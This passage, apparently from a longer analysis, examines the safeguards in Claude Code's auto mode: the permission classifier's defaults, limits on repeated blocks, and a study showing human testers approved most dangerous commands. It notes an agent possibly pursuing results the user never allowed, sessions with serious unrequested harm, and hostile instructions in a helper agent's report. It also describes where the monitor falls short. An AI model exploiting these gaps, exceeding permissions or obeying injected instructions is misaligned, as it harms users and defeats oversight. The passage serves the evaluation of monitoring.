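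Claude Code's default decision for these failures is better than its record of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves an action out of the list of recent denials when the classifier's reply is unreadable or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. Someone who used that list to judge the monitor's reliability would miss these failures.

The block on unresolved deletes reflects the unequal consequences described earlier. The related command `rm -rf "$VAR"/*` is more dangerous because, if the variable is empty, it targets every folder on the disk. Claude Code therefore treats it as a critical delete, handled by a fixed rule instead of the classifier. If nobody answers the prompt within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and tells Claude what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletes immediately until the user sends a new message.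 These rules specify what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, which many review systems leave unspecified.

For repositories, the default leans instead toward allowing uploads. Programmers upload code constantly, and the classifier often can't confirm where it is going, since it doesn't see the results of commands, even one that looks up a repository's visibility. Blocking every unconfirmed upload would stop a lot of routine work. Other rules still block uploads of passwords and personal data, even to private repositories.

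Confidential material that would be acceptable in a private repository remains exposed. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or evidence in the conversation, suggest otherwise. If the repository is actually public, the upload may publish a company's plans, and deleting them later won't remove copies already made. Given that the harm is irreversible and a program can easily check whether a repository is private, this is the least cautious default in the table. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. In August 2026 it announced that auto mode now checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs, so the default should matter mainly when that check can't determine the answer.

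The limit of three blocks in a row makes sense because chance alone would almost never produce them. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three. A run of blocks therefore suggests a common cause. Claude may be pursuing a result that the user never allowed, or the classifier may be missing information about the company's servers. The limit of twenty blocks in a session catches blocks that build up more slowly, though false alarms alone could reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions.

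In March, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the denied action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes the limit on repeated attempts when nobody is watching. A team can restore the limit by writing a small program that Claude Code notifies each time the classifier denies an action.

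Failing open is defensible for a helper agent's finished work because Claude Code has already run the usual checks on each of the helper's actions. Discarding the helper's report wouldn't undo those actions, and anything the main agent does with the report must pass the same checks. The warning still matters because the report could contain hostile instructions that steer the main agent towards actions the classifier would miss.

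### How well people catch dangerous commands

After repeated blocks, auto mode hands the decision to the user, so its safety then depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt. Anthropic published a study of how carefully users do this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscription plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

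The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 937 commands the classifier correctly blocked, testers approved 85%. If users behave like these testers when auto mode hands over to them, most of the dangerous actions the classifier stopped would go ahead. Adding such people as a second check would hardly help either. They caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

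The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A user in auto mode may be more alert than the testers, because they see far fewer prompts and several blocks in a row are a warning. But under the costs assumed earlier, reviewers had to catch a quarter of dangerous commands to be worth consulting, and the testers fell short of that even early in a session.

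Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the result to justify a product decision, so an independent repetition would help. The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the requests in Ji and colleagues' test depended on fine points of permission. The classifier did far worse on those requests, and a user who knows which jobs are hers might do better. The published results also omit how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

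Evidence from real use is consistent with the study but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of those plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but a plan describes an outcome the user cares about, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code. A prompt such as "this will delete three tables" would give the reviewer more to judge than the command alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study measured only how people answer prompts, and reviewing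 one such change with its effects laid out is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.
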